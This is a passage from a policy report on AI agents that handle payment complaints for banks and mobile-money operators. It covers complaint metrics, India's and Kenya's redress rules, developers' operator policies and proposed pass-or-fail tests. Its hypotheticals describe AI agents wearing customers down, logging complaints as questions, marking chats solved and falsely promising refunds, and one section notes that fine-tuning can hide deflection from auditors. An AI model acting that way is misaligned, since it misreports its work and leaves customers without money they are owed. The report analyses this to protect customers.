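Figures from Kenya suggest that the gap is large. M-PESA receives about 40 reversal requests per million transactions. India's private banks have about half an ombudsman complaint per million digital transactions, covering every kind of digital problem. The comparison is rough, since the countries and payment systems differ and a reversal request is much easier to make than an ombudsman complaint. But Safaricom's 4,000 requests a day come to almost 1.5 million a year, which is more than the number of complaints India's ombudsman scheme received about all the banks and lenders it covers. An operator's own records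 are therefore a better place to look for harm than ombudsman data.

Surveys include people who never contacted anybody about a problem. CGAP's finding that half of those who sent mobile money to a wrong person didn't get it back is more informative than any complaint count, because it covers people who made the mistake whether or not they complained. But people can report only the losses they noticed, so the customer in Rupawalla's test who paid her fees twice might have told a surveyor that she'd had no problem.

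### Fewer complaints, same losses

An AI agent handles an early step in this path, so small changes there affect every later count. Suppose the bank in the table replaces its phone line with an AI agent, and recorded complaints fall from 3,000 to 2,000. If the same share of complainants go on to the ombudsman, the office receives about 13 cases instead of 20. The bank could then report one-third fewer complaints at both levels.

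The agent could have achieved this by tracing 1,000 missing payments and returning the money before customers complained. It could also have done so without returning any money, by recording complaints as questions or marking conversations as solved because customers stopped replying. It might have told people to wait five days, after which some forgot, or confidently given a wrong explanation of the refund rules that persuaded others they had no case.

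Complaints can also rise because a service has improved. In *Banks urged to digitise complaint handling*, Said (2026) reports that Nicky Mlelwa, an executive at Absa Bank Tanzania, thinks digital banking often breaks down when a payment fails. He wants banking apps to let customers report a problem, follow its progress and reach a human quickly if necessary. A bank that took this advice would probably record more complaints in the first year, including many that customers would not have reported before, and a regulator that ranked banks by complaints would then penalise it.

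RBI's complaint conversion ratio partly avoids this problem. It is the number of complaints about a bank that reach an ombudsman's office, divided by the number the bank received from its customers. In 2024-25, the ratio fell for every major group of banks except small finance banks. A lower ratio should mean that banks are satisfying more of the people who complain, but an AI agent that logged every enquiry as a complaint would also lower it, by raising the bank's own count without changing anything for customers.

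RBI charges banks with unusually high complaints for part of the cost of handling them, which gives banks some financial reason to care about complaint numbers. For 2024-25 it planned to collect 71.8 million rupees from 31 banks, an average of 2.3 million rupees each, which is too little to drive a large bank's decisions. The saving from needing fewer human advisers is likely to be a stronger motive.

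Four kinds of data would help to separate an AI agent that solves problems from one that wears people down.

| Data | If the agent solves problems | If customers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failed payments refunded within a week | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Customers who ask again about the same payment, by any route | Falls | Rises, at least at first |
| Survey of a random sample of people who contacted the agent | Most have their money | Many don't |
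| Ombudsman cases where the bank has no earlier complaint on record | Stays the same or falls | Rises |

The survey has to include people who hung up or stopped typing, because a satisfaction question at the end of the chat reaches only those who stayed. At that point, the customer may know only that the agent has promised a refund. Asking a week later would show whether the refund arrived.

India already collects something close to the last item. The ombudsmen's offices closed 36,289 complaints because the customer hadn't first gone to the bank, up from 16,397 two years earlier, while all complaints to those offices rose by 26%. Growing awareness of the ombudsman could explain the increase, since newcomers are less likely to know the rule. So could more people describing their problems to chatbots that didn't record a complaint. RBI could find out by asking a few hundred of these customers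 whether they had contacted the bank, and whether a person or a program had answered.

### Regulators' own bots

Some regulators have automated their own services for the public. RBI's helpline received 927,598 calls in 2024-25. A recorded phone menu dealt with 61% of them and staff with 39%, and RBI reports that callers abandoned fewer than 1%.

That last figure seems to overstate how many callers the menu served. The calls that staff answered and the abandoned calls add up exactly to the number that RBI lists outside the menu. So a caller who became confused by the menu and hung up seems to count as served, which is the same weakness the containment rate has.

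Mozambique's central bank has an assistant on WhatsApp and on its website. Its supplier, Proto (2025), calls it an AI agent and says it will improve consumer protection. Proto mostly describes an information service that finds exchange rates, reports and financial laws on the bank's website. Nothing in the description suggests that it can look into a customer's payment, so it counts as a chatbot in this report.

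It works in Portuguese and English. Proto says this makes it accessible to everyone, whatever language they prefer, but most Mozambicans grew up speaking neither. The people who most need help with a dispute are probably less likely to be fluent in Portuguese than the central bank's usual readers.

Proto gives no results for Mozambique. For an older system at the central bank of the Philippines, it reports over 276,000 support sessions a year and says the assistant resolved 89% of queries without a human. If that rate applies to sessions, about 30,000 a year needed a human. Proto doesn't explain how it decided that a query was resolved.

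Pakistan's Mohtasib told a meeting of ombudsmen in Tehran in May 2025 that his office also uses AI tools to close cases efficiently. The summary of his speech doesn't describe the tools. His office closed 31% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, but it also held 44% more formal hearings, so there is no good reason to credit AI for the increase.

### Grading the evidence on AI handling

The evidence on how AI agents and chatbots treat people with a complaint is poor, though some of it is still useful.

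| Evidence | What it measures | Value for judging AI handling |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman reports | Complaints that customers pursued beyond their bank | Good on volume and outcome, but AI cases aren't marked |
| Proto's 89% in the Philippines | Queries that ended without a human | Weak: a supplier's claim, with no definition of success |
| Absa's 40% of queries without a human | The same, in an early trial | Weak, though it comes from the operator itself |
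| The petition about Zuri | One customer's allegations | Weak so far, but the court could order Safaricom to produce its call records |
| App reviews and social media posts | The experience of people who chose to post | Useful for discovering kinds of failure, not for counting them |

Reviews and posts are a little more useful than people usually assume. If many of them describe an AI agent getting stuck in the same loop at the same point in a conversation, an engineer can try to reproduce the fault right away. But they can't show what share of customers the agent fails, and people without a smartphone will rarely appear in them.

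The ombudsman reports would be the easiest of these sources to improve. Ombudsman staff already record the product, bank, location and outcome of each case. If the form also asked whether the customer had been able to reach a human at the bank, RBI could compare outcomes for those who had and those who hadn't, across some 370,000 complaints a year. The data would still leave out customers who gave up before reaching the ombudsman, and only the operator's own records could cover them.

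## The rules on AI, redress and liability

A customer who loses money after dealing with an AI agent depends on her country's rules for redress. The rules that matter most to her determine whether the operator must tell her she is talking to AI, whether she can insist on a human, who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake or a criminal deceives her, what deadlines the operator must meet, and whether it must report the agent's failure.

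India's most specific statements about AI are advisory. The binding rules that will probably help customers most are about fraud and don't mention AI.

### What India's FREE-AI committee proposed

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) announced in December 2024 that it would set up a committee on AI in finance. RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) contains 26 recommendations (FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI). The committee's eight members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft. Its lists of the people and companies consulted include no consumer organisation.

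The committee nevertheless wanted banks to tell customers explicitly when they are dealing with AI, and to let them switch to a human whenever they want. It also wanted AI systems to call customers only from verified phone numbers, which would make it harder for a criminal's bot to pose as the bank's.

However, the right to a human appears only in the text that explains Recommendation 18. The recommendation itself is for a board-approved framework with "transparency, fairness, and accessible recourse mechanisms", so a regulator could adopt it word for word without including the right to a human.

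The committee recommended that banks remain liable for any loss their customers suffer, but that supervisors be lenient about a first failure if the bank had followed safeguards such as audits, incident reports and staged attacks on its own system. The committee feared that punishing every error would lead developers to restrict AI too much.

This is reasonable for a fault that affects one customer, but an AI agent can repeat the same mistake with many. If it tells 1,000 fraud victims a day the wrong refund rule and the bank takes a week to notice, the bank's "first" failure will have misled 7,000 people. The bank would still owe compensation to those who lost money as a result, but many would probably never claim it, so fear of the supervisor may be the bank's main reason to be careful.

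The committee also wanted each bank's board to approve an AI policy that sorts uses by risk. It suggested treating document summaries as low risk and customer-facing chatbots as medium risk. High-risk uses would include autonomous systems that handle customer interactions, make financial decisions or move customers' money. An agent like UPI Help, which can permanently revoke a mandate, would probably count as high risk. Banks would have to run simulated attacks on medium- and high-risk systems at least every six months and keep those systems under human oversight.

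A bank would report AI incidents to its regulator, explaining what went wrong and how it responded. The committee's examples include a chatbot that misinterprets what customers write. The committee set no fixed deadline and proposed no penalty for reporting an incident if the bank disclosed it fully and corrected it in time. Banks would also keep an inventory of their AI systems, with the complaints about each one, and publish information on complaints in their annual reports. Those records would help fill the gap in the ombudsman data, which doesn't identify cases that AI handled.

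The committee's surveys suggest that few banks were ready for this. Only about a third of respondents had a board-level framework for AI, and a quarter had formal processes for handling AI failures. Of the 127 firms using or developing AI, 28% relied on human review and 14% monitored performance in real time. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used AI, and fewer than 10% of the larger ones did.

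### What has become a rule

On 3 December 2026, RBI issued guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), banks remain accountable for the results of every model they use, including those from outside suppliers. Banks should test a supplier's model independently, whatever assurances the supplier gives. A committee of the board should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off.

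This takes up the FREE-AI committee's proposals on governance and accountability. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (Raj, 2026) reports that Governor Sanjay Malhotra had already told banks in August that the final responsibility would be theirs, not the algorithm's.

RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), published in June, is weaker than a binding order. It mostly sets out what banks "should" do, and RBI's binding Directions override it wherever the two conflict. A supervisor can still criticise a bank for ignoring guidance, but a customer would find it hard to base a claim on it.

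The draft had more protection for customers than the reported final version. A summary of the draft by the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, described a duty to disclose the use of AI (DSCI (2026)). EconoTimes' account of the final guidance doesn't mention this duty, so it is unclear whether the final version kept it. The draft also required a kill-switch so that humans could override AI models, according to *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance* in the newsletter All About Fintech. This is a control for the bank and doesn't let a customer ask for a human. RBI may issue further AI-specific requirements but has given no timetable.

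Under the draft, banks should also limit invented answers from customer-facing models, accept complaints about those models, and avoid using any model that harms consumers. The last rule is too broad to enforce as written, because even a very good AI agent will sometimes give a customer a harmful answer. A supervisor would need to know how many such errors to allow.

The guidance covers banks, lenders and credit bureaus but doesn't list payment networks such as NPCI. A bank that offers its customers UPI Help is therefore accountable for the model's results, even though NPCI built the model. NPCI has disclaimed liability for reliance on the model, so the bank would have good reason to test it before offering it. The draft told banks to secure audit rights and enough technical information to test models, and to consider limiting their use of a model if its supplier discloses too little.

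By early December 2026, the committee's ideas on accountability and board oversight had become guidance, but none of its proposals on disclosure, access to a human or incident reports had clearly become binding.

### Who pays for fraud in India

RBI's new fraud rules are binding and apply to payments from 1 January 2027. In June, RBI (2026) issued separate versions for seven kinds of bank. The details here come from the version for payments banks, the *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks - Responsible Business Conduct) Second Amendment Directions, 2026*.

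The older rules date from a 2017 RBI circular and cover only unauthorised payments. ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the new rules a substantial expansion. They also cover payments that a customer approves under "coercion or duress", for example when a caller posing as a police officer threatens to arrest her.

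The bank has to prove that the customer is liable. It must return the whole sum if its own negligence caused the fraud, or if a third party, such as a payment app or phone company, was at fault and the customer reported the payment within five days. If the customer was negligent, she bears the loss until she reports the fraud, apart from any compensation she can claim. The bank bears the loss from any unauthorised payment after that.

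Some of the Directions' examples of customer negligence could be hard on people who need help with their phones. They include giving a PIN to another person "whether intentionally or otherwise". A customer who tells her son her PIN because she can't read could count as negligent if a criminal later obtains it from him.

Customers who were negligent but acted in good faith, and who lost up to 50,000 rupees, can receive 85% of the net loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is less. They must report the fraud within five days both to their bank and to the national cybercrime portal or its helpline, 1930. Each customer can claim only once in their life, and the scheme covers only fraud in the first year of the new rules.

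| Loss, if none of it comes back | Compensation | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rupees | 8,500 rupees | 85% |
| 20,000 rupees | 17,000 rupees | 85% |
| 40,000 rupees | 25,000 rupees | 62.5% |
| 50,000 rupees | 25,000 rupees | 50% |
| 51,000 rupees | Nothing | 0% |

The sudden drop at the end is harsh, but the scheme would still help with most of the losses in this report's examples. RBI pays most of the compensation. On a domestic loss of 20,000 rupees, it pays 13,000, and the customer's bank and the bank that received the money pay 2,000 each. This split makes it easier for banks to approve claims, but gives them less reason to prevent the fraud.

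The definition of fraud seems to leave out many scams in which the customer authorises the payment. It covers threats and cases where a criminal tricks a customer into revealing her PIN and then makes the payment. It doesn't expressly cover a customer who sends the money herself because she believes a lie about an unpaid parcel fee. Yet the Directions' examples of negligence include ignoring a clear warning that a payment is probably a scam, which suggests that RBI had such cases in mind. If a bank read the definition narrowly, an ombudsman could reasonably disagree.

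Several duties will directly affect AI agents. A bank must let customers report fraud at any hour. Its system must register every report as a complaint and immediately send the customer a complaint number. An agent that logs a fraud report as a general question would break this rule. The bank must also act promptly to prevent further unauthorised payments and tell the customer to contact the cybercrime portal or helpline.

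The bank then has 45 days to decide a domestic case and 60 days to decide a cross-border one. If it rejects the claim, it must give reasons. The 2017 circular allowed 90 days but required banks to provisionally credit the disputed sum within ten working days. The new section on fraud doesn't repeat that requirement. A customer with only one account might prefer quick temporary credit to a faster final decision.

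### The ombudsman's shorter window

India also raised the limits on ombudsman awards, in a revised scheme that took effect on 1 July 2026. The ombudsman can now award up to 3 million rupees for losses that follow from a bank's failure, and another 300,000 for distress, harassment and expenses, according to Canara Bank's *Salient Features of The Reserve Bank Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026*. The previous limits were 2 million and 100,000.

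Customers now have 90 days to complain to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) ombudsman, down from about a year. Indian Cooperative's *RBI Ombudsman Framework reduces Complaint Filing window to 90 Days* reports that the limit normally runs from the end of the period in which the bank should have answered. Customers must still complain to the bank first, according to Outlook Money's *RBI Integrated Ombudsman Scheme Takes Effect From July 1*.

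A shorter window for going to the ombudsman makes false reassurance more dangerous. If an AI agent keeps telling a customer that her case is in progress, she may wait until the deadline has passed. An operator could prevent this by including the deadline in the message with her complaint number.

The table shows India's answers to the five questions. Its binding column describes the fraud rules that begin in January 2027.

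| Question | Binding rules | Guidance, drafts and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Must the operator disclose AI? | The fraud rules don't require it | Yes, in the FREE-AI proposals and the June draft |
| Can a customer insist on a human? | Banks must take fraud reports at any hour, but software can do this | Whenever she wants, in the FREE-AI proposals |
| Who bears the loss? | Depends on who was negligent, with limited compensation for customers | The bank pays for customers' losses, in the FREE-AI proposals; it is accountable for its models, in the December guidance |
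| What are the deadlines? | 45 days for domestic fraud, 60 days for cross-border fraud | No fixed deadline for AI complaints in the FREE-AI proposals |
| Must the operator report AI failures? | The bank's board must receive fraud figures, but not separate ones for AI | Yes, to the regulator, in the FREE-AI proposals |

### Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh

The comparison with the other four countries is incomplete. The last column lists questions that still need an answer, and a country may well have a rule on them.

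| Country | Binding law | Guidance and bills | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Right to reconsideration of a solely automated decision; ban on misleading consumers | Data regulator's AI guidance; planned central bank guidance; a senator's AI bill | Disclosure during a chat, scam losses, deadlines, incident reports |
| Nigeria | Right to human intervention in a solely automated decision; anti-money-laundering requirement | Central bank officials' advice to limit AI's access | Disclosure during a chat, scam losses, deadlines, incident reports |
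| Pakistan | Banking Mohtasib's power to decide complaints against banks | Not yet established | All five AI questions |
| Bangladesh | Mobile Financial Services Regulations 2022 | Not yet established | All five AI questions |

In April 2026, when Muthoni described the Zuri petition, Kenya had no AI law, only the senator's bill. Business Today reported that the central bank was separately finalising guidance for the institutions it supervises. Until the bill or the guidance takes effect, customers mainly have to rely on general law. Section 35 of the Data Protection Act requires written notice of solely automated decisions, a much narrower requirement than a duty to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are talking to AI.

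Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 gives people a right over solely automated decisions similar to the one in Kenya's law, including the right to have a human intervene. It has the same weakness for customer service, because an AI agent can mislead somebody without making a decision. The central bank's 2019 Consumer Protection Regulations cover fair treatment, disclosure and complaints, and should apply whether a person or a program serves the customer. The Data Protection Act doesn't determine who pays for an authorised-payment scam, so a victim would have to rely on the central bank's fraud and consumer rules.

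In March 2026, the central bank also ordered financial institutions to install AI-powered systems against money laundering, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigerian businesses lose billions to poor customer service*. Banks have 18 months to comply and had to submit their plans within 90 days. The article promotes a company that sells such systems, so it may exaggerate their benefits. Still, the deadlines show that the regulator can require banks to adopt a specific technology by a set date.

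As reported, the order is about detecting suspicious payments. It doesn't cover what an AI agent tells customers (about refund rules, for example), whether they can reach a human, or who repays them after a scam.

The order could increase the need for good customer service. If the new systems flag more payments, banks may block the accounts of more honest customers, such as the savings-group treasurer. Anti-money-laundering rules often prevent a bank from telling a customer that it suspects her. An AI agent can then do little except repeat that the account is under review, so the treasurer would need a human adviser who can look at her group's records.

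The company in the article, grace ai lab, says its AI agents resolve about 95% of customer contacts and pass the rest to humans. The only results it reports are from hospitality, not banking. A customer's right to insist on a human would matter a great deal under such a design, because otherwise the software determines which customers reach one.

In Pakistan, a customer's route to redress depends on her provider's type of licence, because the Banking Mohtasib has no authority over microfinance banks. Even a strict rule on AI disclosure would not close this gap. In Bangladesh, the Mobile Financial Services Regulations govern services such as bKash, so they are the natural place to look for duties that would apply to a mobile-money operator's use of an AI agent.

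### A false promise of a refund

Suppose that in January 2027 the tailor in Lucknow, who has an account with a payments bank, gets a call from a man posing as a police officer. He threatens to arrest her unless she pays 20,000 rupees. Her app clearly warns that the payment is probably a scam, but she is frightened and approves it.

That evening she tells the bank's AI agent what happened. It replies that the bank will refund the full sum within a week and that she needn't do anything else. Eight days later, a human adviser tells her that the bank doesn't refund payments that customers approved.

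Because she was threatened, her payment counts as fraud under the new definition, although the bank will probably call her negligent for ignoring the warning. She could have claimed 17,000 rupees in compensation if she had contacted the cybercrime portal or helpline within five days. She lost that compensation because the AI agent made her a false promise and told her to do nothing.

The bank can't easily argue that she never complained. Its system had to register her report and send her a complaint number, and the bank had to tell her to contact the cybercrime portal or helpline. The rule that a bank repays losses from fraud caused by its negligence helps her less, because the scam happened before the agent's mistake.

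Her best claim is therefore for the loss the false promise caused. An ombudsman could award her 17,000 rupees, plus an amount for distress. Her claim to the other 3,000 would be weaker, because correct advice would not have got her that money either, unless a quick report would have stopped it before the criminal moved it. The mistake could cost her bank 17,000 rupees instead of its 2,000 share of the compensation, which is a good reason for banks to test what their agents tell fraud victims.

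If the caller had only told her a convincing lie, without a threat, the result could be very different, even though the agent would have behaved just as badly. On a narrow reading of the fraud definition, she would have had no right to compensation even with perfect advice. She would have to show that she lost something else because of the promise, such as the chance to have the money frozen.

Suppose a fake supplier deceives a trader in Kisumu, Kenya, into sending 20,000 shillings. She calls her mobile-money company at once, and an automated assistant wrongly promises a refund in three days. She could rely on Article 46 of the Constitution and on the Consumer Protection Act 2012, which prohibits false and misleading representations. Both fit her case better than section 35 of the Data Protection Act.

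The trader has to prove what the assistant said. The Data Protection Act gives her the right to access her personal data, so she could ask the company for the recording of her call. If the company hasn't kept one, she may have only her own account as evidence.

She also has to show how much money she lost because of the promise. If the criminal had withdrawn the money before she called, the company could argue that a truthful answer wouldn't have saved it. If the money was still in his account, an immediate hold might have saved all 20,000 shillings. The company's payment records would show which happened. A small claims court is probably her most practical option, because Kenya's small claims courts hear claims of up to one million shillings and normally have to decide them within 60 days.

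A Canadian tribunal decided a similar dispute in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the company responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay him. The decision doesn't bind an Indian ombudsman or a Kenyan judge, but its reasoning would apply just as well to a bank.

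### Do banks need rules written for AI?

The Canadian case supports the view that existing law is enough. On this view, a bank is already responsible for what it tells customers, whether through a clerk, a leaflet or a language model. The FREE-AI committee similarly describes India's official position as being that current laws are sufficient for current risks and that financial rules apply regardless of the technology.

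India's fraud rules are good evidence for this view. They don't mention AI, yet they determine much of the tailor's case, from the complaint number to the 45-day limit, and they would apply equally to a scripted chatbot or a careless employee. A law that covered only AI could encourage a bank to return to a scripted menu, which can trap a caller just as easily. New rules can also delay useful services, especially at small banks that can't afford large compliance teams.

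The opposing argument is that a duty does little good if nobody can check whether a bank has met it. Only 18% of the Indian firms using or developing AI kept audit logs. If the tailor's bank had no record of her conversation, a supervisor couldn't tell whether its AI agent had misled her, let alone how many other customers had received the same answer. Each customer could in theory bring a claim, but many would not know the answer was wrong.

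Banks can also satisfy existing rules in ways that regulators may not have intended. India's fraud rules allow banks to take reports by instant message or through an automated phone menu, so a bank could accept reports at any hour without giving customers access to a human at night, when a frightened victim may most need one. The rules also require banks to give their boards a breakdown of fraud by payment type, but those figures might not show that a bank's AI agent was giving victims false advice.

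Banks seem to want more guidance. In the FREE-AI committee's in-depth survey, 85% of respondents wanted a regulatory framework, as did 93% of the institutions in Kenya's survey. They may want certainty about what is allowed more than strict duties, but their answers are evidence against the claim that they would find any new rule an unwelcome burden.

The two sides disagree more about evidence than about liability. Existing law works reasonably well when a customer has lost a known sum and can prove what the AI agent told her, but badly when only the bank has a record of the conversation or when the agent causes thousands of losses too small to pursue. Rules requiring banks to keep conversation records and report serious failures would therefore add more than another statement that banks are accountable.

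Access to a human also needs an explicit rule, which should cover more than AI because a customer stuck in a phone menu needs help as much as one whose request a language model has misinterpreted. Telling customers that they are talking to AI is easy and worth requiring, since those who know may be more careful about trusting it. But disclosure alone would have done little for the tailor, who needed correct advice within five days.

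## What should be required of the operator

The rules that language model developers set for operators are not enough to protect a bank's customers. Some of these rules are strict, but they leave out much of what a customer needs in a payment dispute, and they may not bind a bank that runs the model itself.

### What developers let operators do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly describe how their models should treat an operator's instructions. OpenAI calls an operator a "developer", while in Anthropic's policy "users" includes both operators and customers.

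OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the customer's. An operator can give the model a name, keep it to one subject and steer customers away from competitors' products. The operator can also hide whose model it is using. In one example, a company tells a bot called Fred to conceal that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI counts Fred's evasive answer as correct.

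An operator can't switch off the fixed rules. One of them requires the model to minimize irreversible side effects and to ask before taking a step with serious consequences when the request is unclear. If the tailor in Lucknow writes that she wants a subscription charge stopped, a model that followed this rule would pause the mandate or ask what she meant rather than revoke it on a guess.

The model shouldn't mislead anyone by default, but an operator can override that default with an explicit instruction. A bank could apparently tell the model to describe wrong-number payments as final, even if the bank sometimes reverses them. OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies, so it could act against the bank's account, but some customers would already have given up on their money by then.

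OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such changes "transparent and legible". That is true for someone who can read the system prompt, but the customer can't. OpenAI also trusts that operators who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. Competition is a weak safeguard for a trader whose only account is with the company most of her customers use, and who may never find out that the bot misled her.

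OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the listed changes concern teenagers, and none alters the ranking of operators above customers.

When it announced the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic also distinguished between itself, operators and end users. Its *Usage Policy* contains the conditions that bind a bank directly. (The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies.) A bot that talks to consumers must disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Operators may not spread misleading information about an institution's procedures, and this rule seems to cover a false claim that payments are final. They are also responsible for what their AI agents do through tools.

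For some high-risk uses, including investment advice, credit limits and insurance claims, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. If a company asked Claude to judge how much each customer could borrow on an overdraft like Fuliza, a person would have to check the answers. The list doesn't name payment disputes, so a bank seems free to let Claude refuse the Kisumu trader's reversal without any human involvement.

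The policy waives the review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. A payment hold doesn't meet that condition, because it helps the sender but freezes the recipient's money. Operators therefore can't rely on the same reasoning to have software grant payment requests and leave only refusals to human advisers. Software can reasonably place a short hold, but a contested reversal needs a human adviser.

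Anthropic can warn an operator, slow its access or cut it off. None of these returns a customer's money, and cutting off a bank's only assistant could leave its other customers without help.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. In March 2026 it released a set of scenarios to test how well they do, and it reports broad improvement over time. These tests are of limited use to a bank's customers because the Spec ranks the operator above them, so a model that obeyed an instruction to discourage refund claims could count as compliant. A test of whether customers are protected would need to give the model a valid claim and an operator's instruction that works against it, then check whether the claim gets through.

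### When the bank runs the model itself

NPCI adapted FiMI from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, and describes them in its release notes as suitable for teams that want to customise a model and run it on their own equipment.

The original developer's licence may forbid some uses of such a model. But the developer can't see the bank's conversations with customers, suspend the bank's access, or stop the bank from training the model to behave differently. In practice, then, the developer's policies don't protect customers if the bank misleads them.

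Training can also hide the operator's intentions. An auditor can read an instruction in the system prompt to discourage refund claims. But if the operator has instead trained the model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant talks customers out of claiming refunds, the system prompt may show no sign of this.

Open models let a bank keep customers' data on its own computers, so banning them would be a mistake. It makes more sense to give every operator the same duties, whichever model it uses, and to test how the finished service behaves.

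### Ninety thousand contained contacts

An operator that rewards managers for a high containment rate can cause harm without meaning to mislead anyone. In an invented example, 100,000 customers contact a bank in a month. The AI agent handles 90,000 of them alone, and the other 10,000 reach a human adviser. Of the 90,000, 3,000 still have their problem afterwards.

The containment rate is 90%, and only one in 30 of the contained contacts was left unsolved. But suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 contacts were about money emergencies, such as payments sent to the wrong number, and that 2,000 of the 3,000 unsolved cases were among them. The AI agent then fails 40% of the customers in an emergency and about 1% of everyone else.

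A manager could raise the rate to 92% by making callers answer more questions before they can ask for a human. That keeps another 2,000 people with the AI agent. If half of them don't get their problem solved, unsolved cases rise from 3,000 to 4,000. At $1 per human call, the bank saves $2,000, which appears in the manager's monthly figures. If each of the extra 1,000 customers loses $17, roughly the average mobile-money transaction, they lose $17,000 in total, which those figures don't include.

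A better AI agent could score worse on the same measure. If it sent 15,000 people to human advisers and left only 500 with an unsolved problem, its containment rate would fall to 85%.

The bank can estimate how many of the 90,000 customers didn't get what they needed by phoning a random sample a week later and asking them. In a sample of 1,000, about 33 would say they didn't, which would put the total between roughly 2,000 and 4,000. At three minutes each, the calls would take 50 hours. Some customers won't answer, particularly those whose phones have been stolen, so the bank should try them more than once. A regulator could require any operator that reports a containment rate to report this estimate beside it.

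### Eight requirements and how to test them

Several of the requirements in the table appear in proposals for banks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 controls that an institution can place around an AI agent, and India's FREE-AI committee proposed others. The other requirements are inferences from the failures in Kenya, in India and in the laboratory tests. The thresholds are illustrative, and a regulator could reasonably choose different ones.

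| Requirement | Pass-or-fail test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A human adviser within ten minutes in a money emergency | At least 95 of 100 test calls, by day and night, reach one in time, and none ends without reaching one | FREE-AI committee for access to a human; time limit inferred |
| A case number for every complaint | 200 scripted complaints that avoid the word "complaint" all produce a working number | Reserve Bank of India for fraud reports; the rest inferred |
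| No statement about a payment without a lookup | No false status in 300 conversations where the customer is mistaken about the payment | Hsu and colleagues for answers that rest on evidence; payment rule inferred |
| Read-back before an irreversible action | At least 90 of 100 volunteers reject a wrong amount planted in the read-back | OpenAI for asking first; test adapted from Hsu and colleagues |
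| Spending limits outside the model | The payment system rejects every over-limit request sent to it directly | Hsu and colleagues |
| A minimum score in each language | The agent finds the right payment in 285 of 300 recorded requests and never acts on a wrong one | Inferred |
| No instruction to deflect valid claims | The agent registers at least 196 of 200 valid claims, and an auditor finds no instruction or target that discourages them | Anthropic for the ban on misleading people about procedures; the rest inferred |
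| Logs and incident reports open to the regulator | The operator produces complete records of 50 randomly chosen cases within two working days | FREE-AI committee for incident reports, Hsu and colleagues for logs; deadline inferred |

### Getting help in time

The ten-minute limit is for customers who could still lose money while they wait. The money could be gone within those ten minutes, as in the Kisumu example, so the AI agent should already have placed a hold.

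Operators should identify emergencies from the payment record, for example by looking for a disputed payment in the past day. How upset a caller sounds is a poor guide, and a fraudster can fake it. A caller whom the software repeatedly fails to understand should also get the fast route for emergencies, because she may have an emergency that it can't recognise.

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring a handover in stages, including the time until a person acknowledges the case and the time until that person is competently in control of it. An adviser who answers in two minutes but asks the customer to repeat the whole story is not yet in control. Test callers should use cheap phones, call at night and speak every language on offer. The main cost of these requirements is staff.

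The AI agent should issue a case number whenever a customer reports that money is missing, went to the wrong place or was taken without permission, because the number proves to an ombudsman that the customer went to the bank first. A customer who only asks about the daily limit doesn't need one. The test of the agent should use phrases like "my money hasn't come", which few people would call a complaint.

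Issuing numbers costs very little, but operators may dislike the rise in recorded complaints, so regulators should avoid ranking banks by the raw count.

### Checking before speaking or acting

An AI agent shouldn't tell a customer that a payment has failed, gone through or been returned unless it has just checked the record. In the safest design, ordinary software reads the status from the record and inserts a sentence that a translator has approved. The language model can then explain what happens next, but it can't change "pending" to "complete". If the lookup fails, the agent should say that it can't see the payment and open a case.

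If an AI agent gets through 300 test conversations without a false statement, its true error rate is probably below 1%. An agent with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about once in 20 tries. But at just under 1%, an agent that answers 10,000 payment questions a month could still mislead nearly 100 people, so the operator has to keep checking its logs after launch. The extra lookups use a little more computing and make the customer wait a second or two longer.

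In a read-back, the agent repeats the details of an action and waits for a clear yes. The delay is worthwhile before a payment or a permanent cancellation, but less so before a balance check. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything.

Bank staff can fall into the same habit. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose adding harmless but incorrect actions to the queue that employees approve, and blocking those actions before they take effect. A bank could adapt this test for customers by using paid volunteers, including people who can't read. The AI agent would read back a wrong amount, such as 50,000 naira when the volunteer asked to send 15,000, and the bank would measure how many volunteers notice. If only one in three catches the error, the read-back is poor protection, even if the agent gives one before every payment.

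Spending limits protect the customer when both the model and the read-back fail. They should cover the amount, number and speed of payments. An engineer can test them by bypassing the model and sending requests straight to the payment system, including several small payments that together exceed the limit. The limits cost little to build, but the operator must also pay to handle requests from honest customers to exceed them.

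Hsu and colleagues also list the simpler control of not giving the AI agent the tool at all. FiMI scored well at looking up payments and badly at pausing mandates. An operator could let such a model look up payments but send customers who want to pause a mandate to an ordinary menu.

### A minimum in each language

A service can score well on average across languages and still fail all its Hausa speakers. The operator should therefore test each language separately, using recordings of real phone calls and the mixtures of languages its customers use. The test should measure whether the AI agent finds the right payment, not its word error rate.

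Recording and checking 300 requests in a language might take one person a few weeks. Fluent testers may be harder to find for languages with fewer speakers. A supplier could spread the cost by building one test set for several operators.

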